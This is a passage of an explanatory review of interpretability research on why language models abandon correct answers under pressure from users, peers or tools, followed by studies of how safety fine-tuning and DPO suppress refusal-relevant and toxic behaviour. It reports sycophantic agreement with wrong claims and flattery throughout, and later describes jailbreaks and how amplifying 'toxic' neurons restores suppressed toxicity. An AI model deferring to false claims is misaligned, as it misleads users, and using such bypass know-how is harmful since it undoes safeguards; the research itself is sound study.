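
The predictions below assume that experimenters use natural signal strengths, fix the normalisation and test for backups. Reuse has its own column because it often gives the same result as an added mechanism until researchers examine the base model or a repair's side effects.

| Test | Suppression | Added mechanism | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
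| Share of a third answer | Rises along with the chosen wrong answer | Falls, if the mechanism favours one wrong answer | Falls, if the machinery favours one wrong answer |
| Restoring the fallen signal to its healthy level | Good behaviour returns | Little change, since the correct signal did not fall | Little change, unless the reused machinery suppresses that signal |
| Injecting the risen signal into a healthy run | No failure, unless the signal is the suppressor | The failure appears | The failure appears |
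| Resetting changed features | Resetting the fallen ones repairs the failure | Resetting the risen ones repairs it | Resetting the risen ones repairs it |
| Ablating the suspected component and its backups | Good behaviour returns if the component was the suppressor | The failure stops and other behaviour stays intact | The failure stops but other abilities suffer |
| Comparison with the base model | The correct computation is present in both | The component or connection is absent from the base model | The component is present, with another function or less influence |
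| Relearning good behaviour | Fast | Depends on the size of the mechanism and on whether the correct computation survived | Depends on how far other abilities rely on the machinery |
| Pruning weights that support the failure | Good behaviour returns if the pruned weights include the suppressor | A small, separate set of weights stops the failure | No set stops the failure without harming ordinary tasks |

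## Sycophancy: correct answers abandoned under pressure

Sycophancy includes praising a user's poor work and endorsing a user's moral judgements. Studies of its mechanism mostly examine factual sycophancy, in which someone in the conversation asserts a wrong answer and the model fails to give the correct one it would otherwise have given. This form suits tests of suppression and added circuitry because experimenters can first check that the model answers correctly without pressure, then trace what happens to that answer under pressure.

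The main studies disagree about what happens when a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that pressure suppresses the model's reasoning. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that the model detects the error but still agrees with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad) treats deference to users as part of a general, mostly useful tendency to revise answers in response to new information.

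### Three peers with the same wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo took 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. For example, when asked what Kant thought was the only thing we can call good without qualification, the model picked "a good will". They then asked each question again, adding short arguments from three other models for the same wrong option, followed by a statement that all three agreed. Each prompt ended with the opening words of an answer, so the next token had to be an option letter.

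They call the share of questions lost to pressure the yield. It is a reading of the model's internals, not a count of printed answers. A question counts as lost when the model's state at layer 25 lies closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the typical state for the correct one. The yield depended heavily on how the wrong answer reached the model:

| Source of the wrong answer | Yield (per cent) |
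|---|---|
| Three unnamed arguments, with no closing line | 36 |
| The user alone, insisting | 44 |
| Three named models, with the line that all agree | 76 |
| Three unnamed arguments, with the line that all agree | 81 |
| Three named models, placed in the model's own earlier turns | 98 |
| Three named models, returned by a tool | 98 |

The claim of unanimity had more effect than the arguments. When the peers gave deliberately feeble reasons, the yield fell to 30 per cent for named models in the user's message, but was still almost 100 per cent when a tool returned the peers' answers. The claim was less effective when it was less believable. Under a prompt that showed three arguments, "3 out of 3 sources" produced a yield of 82 per cent and "100 out of 100 sources" only 65. If one of the three named models argued for the correct answer, the yield dropped from 76 to 5 per cent. A dissenter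 who stated the correct answer without an argument had most of that effect.

These responses look more like a crude weighing of testimony than giving in to pressure. Agreement among the peers counts for a lot. The quality of their reasons matters when the peers appear in the user's message, but hardly at all when a tool returns their answers. The exact figures need some caution. Without the forced opening, four wrong peers produced a yield of 68 per cent instead of 80. When the researchers refitted the measure on 2,000 questions instead of 400, the 68 per cent figure fell to 49, and the yield with four *correct* peers rose from 8 per cent to 39. Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute these changes to the wider range of questions in the larger set and keep the forced opening as their main measure.

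### When the wrong answer reaches the model's output

Pressure cut the probability of the correct answer by 0.76. To find where this drop occurs, the researchers patched the state at the last position, just before the option letter, with the state from a run without peers. Patching recovered none of the drop at layers 10 to 12, 0.29 at layer 14, 0.67 at layer 16, and nearly all of it from layer 18 onwards.

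The early patches probably fail because attention heads in later layers can still attend to the peers' text and move information from it to the last position, where the model forms its answer. These heads have finished doing so by layer 18, so the peers' claim reaches the last position between layers 14 and 18.

Patching components separately supports this reading. Restoring only the attention output recovered 0.23 at layer 14 and 0.55 at layer 17, while restoring only the MLP output changed the probability by less than 0.02 at any layer in the window. Only attention moves information between positions, so a failure that starts with text elsewhere in the prompt should pass through it. Mistral 7B showed the same window and the same division between attention and MLPs. The dissenter also has an effect at these layers. On 50 questions, copying the layers' states from a run with a dissenter into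 a run without one raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.18 to 0.60.

None of this settles whether the incoming information suppresses the correct answer or writes a wrong one. Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the correct letter from unpressured states, then applied it to pressured ones. If pressure had only weakened the signal, the probe's accuracy would have fallen towards 25 per cent, the rate for guessing among four options. At the last layer it fell to 19 per cent with named peers, and to 1.5 per cent when the peers' text appeared in the model's own earlier turns.

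A probe that is almost always wrong is picking up a clear signal for something else. Kumarappan and Mujoo call this substitution. They treat it as a fact about the readout, separate from the underlying mechanism, which they consider to be suppression. But some component must have written the wrong letter into the state, or at least shifted the state towards it. An obvious candidate is an attention head that copies an asserted answer from the prompt. Language models need such copying to answer questions about any document, so this would be reuse of existing circuitry. The experiments do not directly test whether such a head is responsible.

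### What the feature reset shows

The main evidence that pressure suppresses sound reasoning, rather than activating a new circuit, comes from selectively resetting features at layer 19. Resetting the features whose activation fell under pressure cut the wrong answer's probability by 15.6 percentage points, while resetting those whose activation rose cut it by only 2.3.

The correct answer gained only 1.8 of the 15.6 points of freed probability, when an even split among the three other options would have given it about 5. Resetting both groups did little better, giving it 3.5 of 21.9 points. This weakens the case for suppression, because if pressure had been suppressing a finished computation, the correct answer should have taken most of the freed probability.

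A second intervention, which the researchers present as further evidence for the same conclusion, has a similar problem. They averaged the difference between pressured and unpressured states at layer 25 and subtracted four times that average from the pressured states. The wrong answer lost 32.5 points and the correct answer gained 10.5, almost exactly a third of that amount. That is what would happen if the edit removed the preference for the peers' answer and left the model with no preference among the other answers. But patching in the whole unpressured state restored the correct answer almost completely, so most of what produces it lies outside the features and the direction that these edits changed.

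Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret the result as suppression followed by a choice among the remaining options. This is possible, and the autoencoder may partly explain the poor recovery. Passing the states through it without resetting anything lowered the wrong answer's probability by 9.4 points, a drop they subtract from their results, and the test covered only 50 questions. An imprecise intervention could fail to restore a computation that is still present. Even then, the experiment would not have demonstrated suppression, and the poor recovery would not be evidence for it.

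Most of the fallen features respond to humanities subject matter, and a few respond to particular option letters, so the name "clean-reasoning features" overstates their connection to reasoning. The autoencoder also keeps only the 91 strongest features of each state, so when a new feature enters the list, another drops out. Some features may have "fallen" only because the peers' text brought others in.

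The risen features also have some effect. Resetting both groups lowered the wrong answer by 4 points more than the two separate resets combined, which suggests that the risen features matter more once the fallen ones are restored. Because the reset comes after the layers that cause the damage, it supports a narrower claim than the published one, namely that by layer 19 the fallen features account for more of the wrong answer's lead than the risen features do.

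### Heads that register a false claim

Pandey instead asks whether a model that agrees with a false belief has detected that the belief is false. The study covers twelve open models from five companies, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a bare statement is true or false. The two sets use different facts.

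For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output changes when the claim is false instead of true:

w = ‖W(v_false − v_true)‖

Here v_false and v_true are the head's average internal outputs on false and true claims, W is the matrix through which the head writes to the residual stream, and the bars denote length. Pandey ranked the heads separately for the two sets of prompts and compared the top of each list. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, the two lists shared 13 of their top 15, when about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67.

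Control tasks suggest that the overlap concerns correctness. In Gemma, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 when the true-or-false task was replaced with another that required judging an answer, but fell to 5 when the task no longer required judging correctness. Pandey also traced the connections between heads in Gemma and in Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Connections that mattered for one task mattered almost equally for the other, with correlations above 0.97.

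However, both rankings compare false claims with true ones, regardless of whether the model agreed. They show that a model uses much the same heads to register that a claim is false, whether a user asserts it or it stands alone. They do not identify heads that produce agreement, although Pandey calls the result a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying.

The stronger claim, that models "register the error and agree anyway", requires the error signal to be present in the runs where the model agrees with a wrong user. An average over all runs cannot show this. Gemma 2 2B agreed with only 28 per cent of wrong users, so its average mostly reflects runs in which it did not agree.

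Pandey separates runs where the model resisted pressure from runs where it gave in, in an analysis that reads a provisional answer from each layer. In Gemma, the gap between the two groups, measured in log-odds, peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and shrank to 8.9 by the end. Pandey interprets this as detection of the error followed by an override. But if the model had registered the error equally clearly in both groups, they should have looked alike in the middle layers and separated late. The large gap in the middle suggests that the model registered the error less clearly in the runs where it gave in. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, so the pattern does not hold at every size.

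### Whether these heads cause agreement or restrain it

When Pandey disabled the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, agreement with wrong users rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. In this model, the heads reduce agreement by carrying the signal that the user is wrong.

Removing a direction gives a similar result. Pandey computed a "sycophancy direction" by subtracting the model's average state when the user is correct from its average state when the user is wrong. Projecting this direction out of Gemma 2 27B raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5 to 100 per cent. Since removing it makes the model agree with everyone, the direction is better described as a signal that the user is wrong. Its effect on Gemma's vocabulary fits that description, as one end favours words like "neither" and "none" and the other favours "yup" and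 "agreed".

Silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every wrong user in the test. Its agreement fell by 61 points. The same selection procedure therefore found heads that reduce agreement in one model and increase it in another.

A small piece of algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a set of heads pushes towards agreement by an amount

a − bx

where x is 1 if the user is wrong and 0 if the user is right. The constant a is a general push towards agreement, and b is the correction for error. Pandey's ranking compares wrong users with correct ones, so a cancels and the ranking depends on b alone. Silencing the heads on a wrong claim removes a − b. If a is 1 and b is 3, the heads contribute −2 and silencing them increases agreement, as in Gemma. If a is 3 and b is 1, they contribute +2 and silencing them reduces agreement, as in Qwen. In both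 cases the heads register the error.

A fairer test of b would replace the heads' output with what they output when the user is correct, leaving the general push in place. Pandey made such substitutions, and they also moved the balance between agreeing and disagreeing in opposite directions in Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share base weights. The formula is too simple for some models, perhaps because later components use the same signal differently.

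Another experiment suggests, but does not establish, that the shared heads can produce sycophancy on their own. Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. Restoring two heads returned Gemma 2 2B to its usual rate of agreement with wrong users. Phi-4 agreed with 1 per cent of wrong users when intact and 41 per cent with only one of its 1,600 heads restored. However, a model without its other heads can hardly process the question, and measuring agreement only with wrong claims cannot distinguish deference from a general tendency to say yes.

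The claim that the heads control deference and leave knowledge untouched also needs qualifying. Qwen3-8B scored 50 per cent on the true-or-false task, the rate for guessing, both before and after its heads were silenced, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. Gemma and Qwen2.5-32B give better evidence, since both started near 69 per cent and stayed there. This implies that other components can also judge statements true or false. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the output of each of the 57 shared heads with its average had no clear effect on sycophancy either, which Pandey attributes to backups elsewhere in such a large model.

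In Gemma, then, the experiments identify a mechanism that reduces agreement with wrong claims. Something else must push the model towards agreement on the 28 per cent of wrong claims it accepts, and the silencing experiment does not locate it. It could be a product of post-training, a tendency of the base model or the general mechanism for reading claims in a prompt.

### Late overrides and control systems

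According to Pandey's summary, *When Truth Is Overridden*, an earlier study by Wang, Li and colleagues, examined seven models of about 7 billion parameters and found that a user's opinion overrides the answer in late layers. This seems to contradict the window at layers 14 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is near the middle of the model's 32 layers.

Results from Kumarappan and Mujoo remove much of the conflict. When a single user insisted on a wrong answer to a humanities question, the wrong answer first overtook the correct one at layer 27, compared with layer 17 under pressure from three peers. When a single user did the same on questions that require calculation, the change came at layer 16. The depth of the override varies with the kind of pressure and the kind of question, even within one model. (These figures mark the layer at which a wrong answer becomes readable, which may come later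 than its cause.)

Pandey also connects sycophancy to work by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt on prompts that contain wrongly labelled examples. The models they studied computed the right label in the middle layers, and then heads in later layers copied the wrong label from the examples. A copying mechanism with many ordinary uses suppressed the correct answer, even though there was no user to please.

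Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, study sycophancy on a coarser scale, using groups of sparse autoencoder features that respond to similar tasks. They find 270 such groups in Gemma 2 2B and label each with a function, such as fact retrieval or ethical evaluation. They then compare the groups' activity in normal and faulty responses. In sycophancy, activity differed more in groups associated with controlling behaviour than in groups associated with representing facts. Sun and colleagues infer that the model's beliefs remain largely intact and that sycophancy results from how the model regulates its output.

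This agrees with Pandey's view that the model still has the relevant knowledge, but it is hard to reconcile with Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that activity falls in features for subject matter. A difference in activity does not show which group caused the response, and the conclusion depends on the labels. An altered control system could be suppressing a correct answer, promoting agreement, or both.

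### Whether post-training causes sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people rate a response more highly when it affirms the user, and that models trained to imitate their ratings do the same. Reinforcement learning on such ratings would then reward agreeing with the user, even when the user is wrong.

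Base models have not been trained for approval, so comparing them with assistants is a direct check on whether that training causes the yielding. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models and assistants from four families under three kinds of pressure. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model yielded at least as often as the assistant. Both exceptions came from Mistral. The sharpest contrast was in Qwen, where the base model yielded on 92 per cent of questions and the assistant on 38 per cent when the peers' text appeared in the model's own earlier turns.

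The comparison shows that the tendency to follow peers can exist before post-training, but a base model that does so may not be committing the same failure. A passage in which three sources agree on option A, followed by "The correct answer is (", most plausibly continues with A, so a base model that answers A is predicting well. Following the sources becomes an error when developers turn the model into an assistant that should answer truthfully, so one can also describe the assistant's sycophancy as something post-training failed to remove.

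Post-training can make the tendency stronger or weaker. Pandey found that agreement with users who were wrong fell from 39 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but updated post-training. Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained further on preferences, showed 3.6 times as much sycophancy as Mistral. A formal analysis by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, which Kumarappan and Mujoo cite, concludes that learning from human feedback amplifies a tendency that the base model already has.

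Pandey tested the effect of training more directly using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two candidate answers. Training on 1,000 pairs that rewarded correcting wrong users and agreeing with right ones reduced sycophancy from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Control models received the same amount of training on shuffled preferences. A probe that Pandey trained to tell when a user was wrong recognised false statements about equally well in all versions of the models.

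The shared heads also remained after Meta's update. Of the top 72 heads on each list, 57 were shared in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. Pandey concludes that post-training masks the circuit for sycophancy without removing it. But if the heads mainly register error, successful training would have to keep them, because a model cannot correct a user's mistake without detecting it.

One of Pandey's results supports this second reading. Projecting out the error direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. The newer model's rate rose to about 30 per cent, not far below the older model's normal rate. Much of the improvement therefore seems to depend on the error signal, and Meta's update may have trained the model to use a signal it already had.

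All these tests concern facts. Approval during training may matter more for flattery, where the model has no stored answer that competes with the pleasing one. Kumarappan and Mujoo leave that question open.

### Deference as a form of updating

Shapira and colleagues question whether a user's endorsement of a wrong answer has any special effect. They tested two commercial models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They gave the models multiple-choice questions they could answer and added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. They kept the option fixed and varied the source of the endorsement, which could be the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several sources in agreement or a lookup tool.

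The models followed credible sources far more often than they followed users, and they followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 per cent. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. Tools were prominent among the sources the models followed, which is consistent with Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that models yielded 98 per cent of the time when the same arguments appeared in a tool's output.

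An unsupported claim influenced the models somewhat more when it came from the user than from a friend or another third party. The models may treat users as somewhat better informed, or they may both update on the claim and have a separate tendency to accommodate users.

To test whether models agree out of politeness, the researchers varied who would see the answer. In one condition, the user would read it and could respond. In the other, only a private grader would see it. The score depended only on factual accuracy in both conditions. If a model still held its original answer and agreed only to be polite, it should have gone back to the correct answer when the user could not see it. But the wrong claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

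To check that the models had not simply ignored the instructions, the researchers gave them a side task with two choices, one of which earned points only if the user received the reply. This confirmed that the models could use the information about the audience when it mattered, which counts against the idea that they agree deliberately to please the user. Approval could still be a cause during training, because a model could learn from human ratings to agree regardless of who is reading.

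The results for the two Claude models show why the distinction matters. In this test, the model had at first answered half the questions wrong, and for those the added sentence endorsed the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time, so Opus would appear much less sycophantic on a standard test. But Opus also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet. The difference between source and user was 6 percentage points for Opus and 20 for Sonnet. Opus was less likely to change its answers in general, and it distinguished less between good and poor reasons for changing them.

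Differences between models could have other causes, such as how confident each was in its first answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested simple remedies for sycophancy on one model at a time, mainly prompts that warned against deferring too much to the user. Remedies that reduced deference to users also reduced deference to credible sources, and the two reductions correlated at about 0.9.

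### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Behaviours can rise and fall together without relying on the same parts of a model. To test for shared parts, Shapira and colleagues applied B-TAP, a pruning method that Orgad had developed with other colleagues, to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 512 examples in which the model gave in to a user to select weights, while protecting those needed for neutral questions and general instructions. They then set 1,000 of the several billion weights in each model to zero.

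Pruning reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. On new questions with familiar wording, the share of answers that users could change fell from 57 to 38 per cent in Llama and from 51 to 29 per cent in Qwen. Pruning also reduced sycophancy under kinds of pressure absent from the selected examples. When users pushed back after the model had answered, the rate fell from 85 to 49 per cent in Llama and from 38 to 15 per cent in Qwen. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices changed almost nothing. Pruning left general abilities mostly intact, though Qwen lost between 3 and 4 points on both a broad test of academic knowledge and a programming test.

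The researchers had used no claims from credible sources to select the weights. If the selected weights served only deference to users, pruning should have left the models' response to such sources alone. They measured that response as movement in the log-odds of the asserted answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. On this scale, going from a probability of 0.05 to 0.5 is a movement of about 2.9. These are the average movements before and after pruning:

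| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Change | Qwen2.5 7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer, model was right | 5.59 → 3.63 | −35% | 16.37 → 9.42 | −42% |
| Credible source asserts a wrong answer, model was right | 6.49 → 3.88 | −40% | 24.97 → 15.91 | −36% |
| User asserts the correct answer, model was wrong | 5.91 → 2.95 | −50% | 19.06 → 13.29 | −30% |
| Credible source asserts the correct answer, model was wrong | 6.14 → 2.86 | −53% | 24.86 → 18.72 | −25% |

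Pruning weakened all four responses in both models. In Llama it reduced warranted corrections more than the sycophancy it was meant to remove. In Qwen it reduced sycophancy more, so the two behaviours were partly separable. Both models could still learn arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for a positive review, from a few examples about as well as before, so they had not lost the general ability to use their prompts.

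Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples in which the model followed a credible source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were also in the original set. Two random sets of that size, drawn from billions of weights, would have essentially no overlap. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy reproduced 70 to 85 per cent of the weights, so that is roughly the largest overlap one could expect.

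This is the strongest evidence for reuse in factual sycophancy, because it comes from removing parts of the model and checking a behaviour that the removal did not target. However, roughly two thirds of the weights behind sycophancy did not appear in the other set, and some of them may serve deference to users in particular. The protected examples also included no cases of warranted updating, so the method could remove weights that both sycophancy and warranted updating depend on. A selection that also protected warranted updating might reduce sycophancy with less damage to it. Shapira and colleagues leave separating the two behaviours to future work.

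The account does not extend to flattery, and "sycophancy" probably covers several mechanisms. After pruning, Llama was as likely as before to give overly positive feedback on users' work, and Qwen was slightly more likely to. Measures of how readily the models validated users' feelings and framing hardly changed. Pandey reports a similar limit for agreement with opinions that have no factual answer. Many of the same heads were active, but these heads wrote along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual error, and silencing them had small and inconsistent effects.

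### Where the findings agree and conflict

For factual sycophancy, the three studies fit reuse of existing circuitry better than the simpler accounts of suppression or added circuitry. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, the model picks up the wrong answer by attending to other text, and the answer's influence depends on unanimity and on the channel it comes through. Shapira and colleagues find the same sensitivity to sources in commercial models and trace part of it to shared weights. The heads Pandey identifies are involved both in judging bare statements and in responding to users. The model fails because it gives an unsupported assertion too much weight or its own error signal too little.

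No study has found a component that exists only to make models agree with users, but the methods used were poorly suited to finding one. The feature reset came after the critical layers, Pandey's ranking did not account for whether the model agreed, and the pruning left most of the selected weights without a known second function. An added mechanism could still strengthen deference to users on top of general updating. Users influence models more than third parties do, which is the kind of effect such a mechanism would produce.

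The studies also disagree about the role of MLPs. Kumarappan and Mujoo found no role for them in Llama 3.1 8B. Pandey removed 16 MLPs from Qwen2.5-72B one at a time, and 14 of the removals changed what the shared heads wrote about the user's error. Removing some late MLPs also had large effects on agreement through routes that bypass those heads. The larger model may spread the computation across more components. Alternatively, MLPs may help turn a claim into an answer without responding to pressure themselves, in which case removing one would have an effect but patching in its healthy output would not.

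The accounts conflict most over what the model still represents when it gives in. On Pandey's account, the model retains the signal that the user is wrong but agrees anyway. On the updating account, the model treats the user's claim as evidence, so the signal should weaken as the claim becomes more credible. Kumarappan and Mujoo's probe results lean towards the updating account, because the last position clearly encoded the wrong answer under the strongest pressure. However, the correct answer might have survived at other positions or in a form the probe could not read.

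One experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would train a probe on bare statements to detect falsehood, then apply it only to runs in which the model gave in, while varying the credibility of the source. If the probe's signal stayed strong whoever made the claim, something downstream would be overriding it, and the right repair would be to restore its influence. If the signal weakened as the source became more credible, there would be no intact judgement to restore, and a repair would have to change how much weight the model gives to unsupported claims.

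## What safety training changes: toxicity and refusal

Developers use safety training to suppress behavior on purpose, whereas researchers studying sycophancy ask whether training has suppressed something good. A base model can write insults and instructions for making weapons because its training text contains such material, and safety training is meant to stop it from doing so.

Safety training could delete an unwanted ability, or leave it in place and add something that blocks it. In the second case, suppression and added circuitry are both correct explanations, because the unwanted computation survives and an added mechanism suppresses it. The added mechanism could be a new component, an amplified version of something the base model already had, or small changes throughout the network. Its form affects how easily an attack or further training can undo it.

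### Wrappers over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability that a model already has, adds a small step that transforms its result, or amplifies another relevant ability. To tell these apart, they had to know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning, so they worked mostly with small models and artificial tasks.

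In the main task, a model first learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b". In many of the fine-tuning strings, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", which gave the model a shortcut. If f(x) is the number of a's in string x, the model could answer

g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1

The shortcut correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and two b's, which is wrong. Jain and colleagues call the added step g a wrapper.

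Whether the model learned a wrapper depended on how many of the counting questions in pretraining were about "b". When only one in a thousand was, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When three in ten were, and some fine-tuning strings lacked the shortcut, the model learned to count b's properly by amplifying an ability it already had, which is a case of reuse.

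Models with a wrapper performed poorly when asked to count a's, but they retained the old ability. A linear probe could usually read the number of a's from their intermediate layers. After gentle fine-tuning, pruning just 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's correctly and damaged the new task.

The researchers also retrained the models to count a's and measured how long recovery took. A model with a wrapper needed about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had practised counting b's instead of a's needed about 4,500. Models that had practised counting b's often enough not to need a wrapper recovered much faster, in 100 to 1,000 steps. The researchers describe the ability as returning after "only a few gradient steps", which makes recovery sound faster than these figures show.

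A test with children's stories gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Under one of the most thorough removal procedures, a classifier found twists in 12 per cent of stories, the same share as for a control model pretrained without any twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent for the control. After 3,000 steps, it was 75 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 81 per cent for the control, so the surviving ability helped the model relearn twists faster at first but gave it no lasting advantage.

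These results come from fine-tuning at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. At the higher rate, the probe sometimes recovered less of the old ability, and in one set of models the attention patterns changed when no shortcut was available. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate therefore produces a thin wrapper when a small adjustment to an existing ability is enough, but other fine-tuning may not.

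### How safety training separates unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar mechanism in safety training. A request is often unsafe only because of how its parts combine. Designing a bicycle and asking about the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. They built an artificial language with this property, in which each instruction paired an operation with an object. They then trained small models to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a single "null" token, a stand-in for refusal.

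They compared three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and a form of unlearning that also makes the unwanted answers less probable. For each they examined the change ΔW in the first weight matrix of an MLP, mainly in the last two layers. The change acted along a few directions, and each contributed a term of the form

ΔW·x ≈ s(v·x)u

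where x is the input to the MLP, v is the pattern in the input that triggers the change, u is the direction that the change adds, and s is its strength. For safe instructions v·x was close to zero, and for unsafe ones it was larger. If s is 2, and v·x is 1.5 for an unsafe instruction and 0 for a safe one, the change adds 3u to the first and nothing to the second.

As a result, unsafe instructions formed their own cluster inside the model. A single direction came to account for nearly 62 per cent of the variation within that cluster, measured by singular values, compared with 12 per cent for safe instructions.

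Jain and colleagues also found that u lay mostly outside the directions that the original matrix could produce from any input. On its own, this is weak evidence of novelty. The inner layer of an MLP is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so the original matrix's outputs span at most a quarter of the inner layer's dimensions. A random vector would have a component of about 87 per cent of its length (√¾) outside that span. More informative is the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, whose changes stayed closer to what the original matrix could produce.

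The causal evidence comes from scaling ΔW, the weight change made by safety training. The researchers replaced the original weights W with W + αΔW, where α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 the model after it. As α rose, the separation between safe and unsafe instructions increased. Raising α above 1 made the supervised fine-tuned model more robust to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe instructions. In this setting, safety training added something specific to unsafe inputs, but it did not respond to successful jailbreaks, which produced internal states like those of safe instructions.

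Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in real models when they gave 500 safe and unsafe instructions to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and their chat versions. However, they compared the pretrained models with chat versions that had been through all of post-training, so parts of it other than safety training may have contributed to the clusters.

### The dispute over toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO reduces toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a base model with 24 layers. Their analysis starts from the fact that an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

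MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = φ(kᵢ·x)

Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly the state x activates it. It also has a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation mᵢ. The function φ is close to zero for most negative inputs.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not, then looked for the value vectors closest to it. The closest ones made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the final layer reduced the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, reduced it to 0.208.

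This training left the toxic neurons almost unchanged, and the model's weights before and after it had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout. But the residual stream reaching the toxic neurons had shifted to a region where it activated them less. This shift came from small changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, but GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative value instead of zero. A small change to the neuron's value vector therefore pushes the residual stream slightly in the direction opposite to that change, and thousands of these pushes add up.

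To confirm that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven of them by ten, so that the shifted state activated them again. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its original level. They concluded that DPO had left the capability in place and trained the model to bypass it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, found that quieter toxic neurons explain only part of DPO's effect. The researchers applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B and recorded each neuron's average activation afterwards. They then set the toxic neurons in the original models to these averages to see how much of the reduction in toxicity this would reproduce. For the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, it reproduced 24 per cent of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral, 3 per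 cent in Llama and 2.5 per cent in Gemma. Using only neurons whose value vectors favoured recognisably toxic words reproduced between 0.4 and 20 per cent.

The rest of the reduction came from neurons that have no obvious connection with toxic words. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is mᵢ(vᵢ·w), where w is the toxicity direction found by a probe. DPO lowered this contribution in 52 to 58 per cent of neurons and raised it in the others. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The activations below are invented to show how each group reduces toxicity, assuming vᵢ·w is 1 or −1. The last two columns give the groups' actual shares of these neurons.

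| Value vector points | Activation | Contribution to toxicity | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 2.0 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | −0.2 → −0.3 | −0.2 → −0.3 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | 1.0 → 1.1 | −1.0 → −1.1 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | −0.2 → −0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues considered only neurons of the kind in the top row. In the second row, neurons that already reduced toxicity slightly now reduce it a little more. In the third, neurons that oppose toxicity become more active. In the bottom row, neurons had negative activations that added a little toxicity, and these activations move closer to zero.

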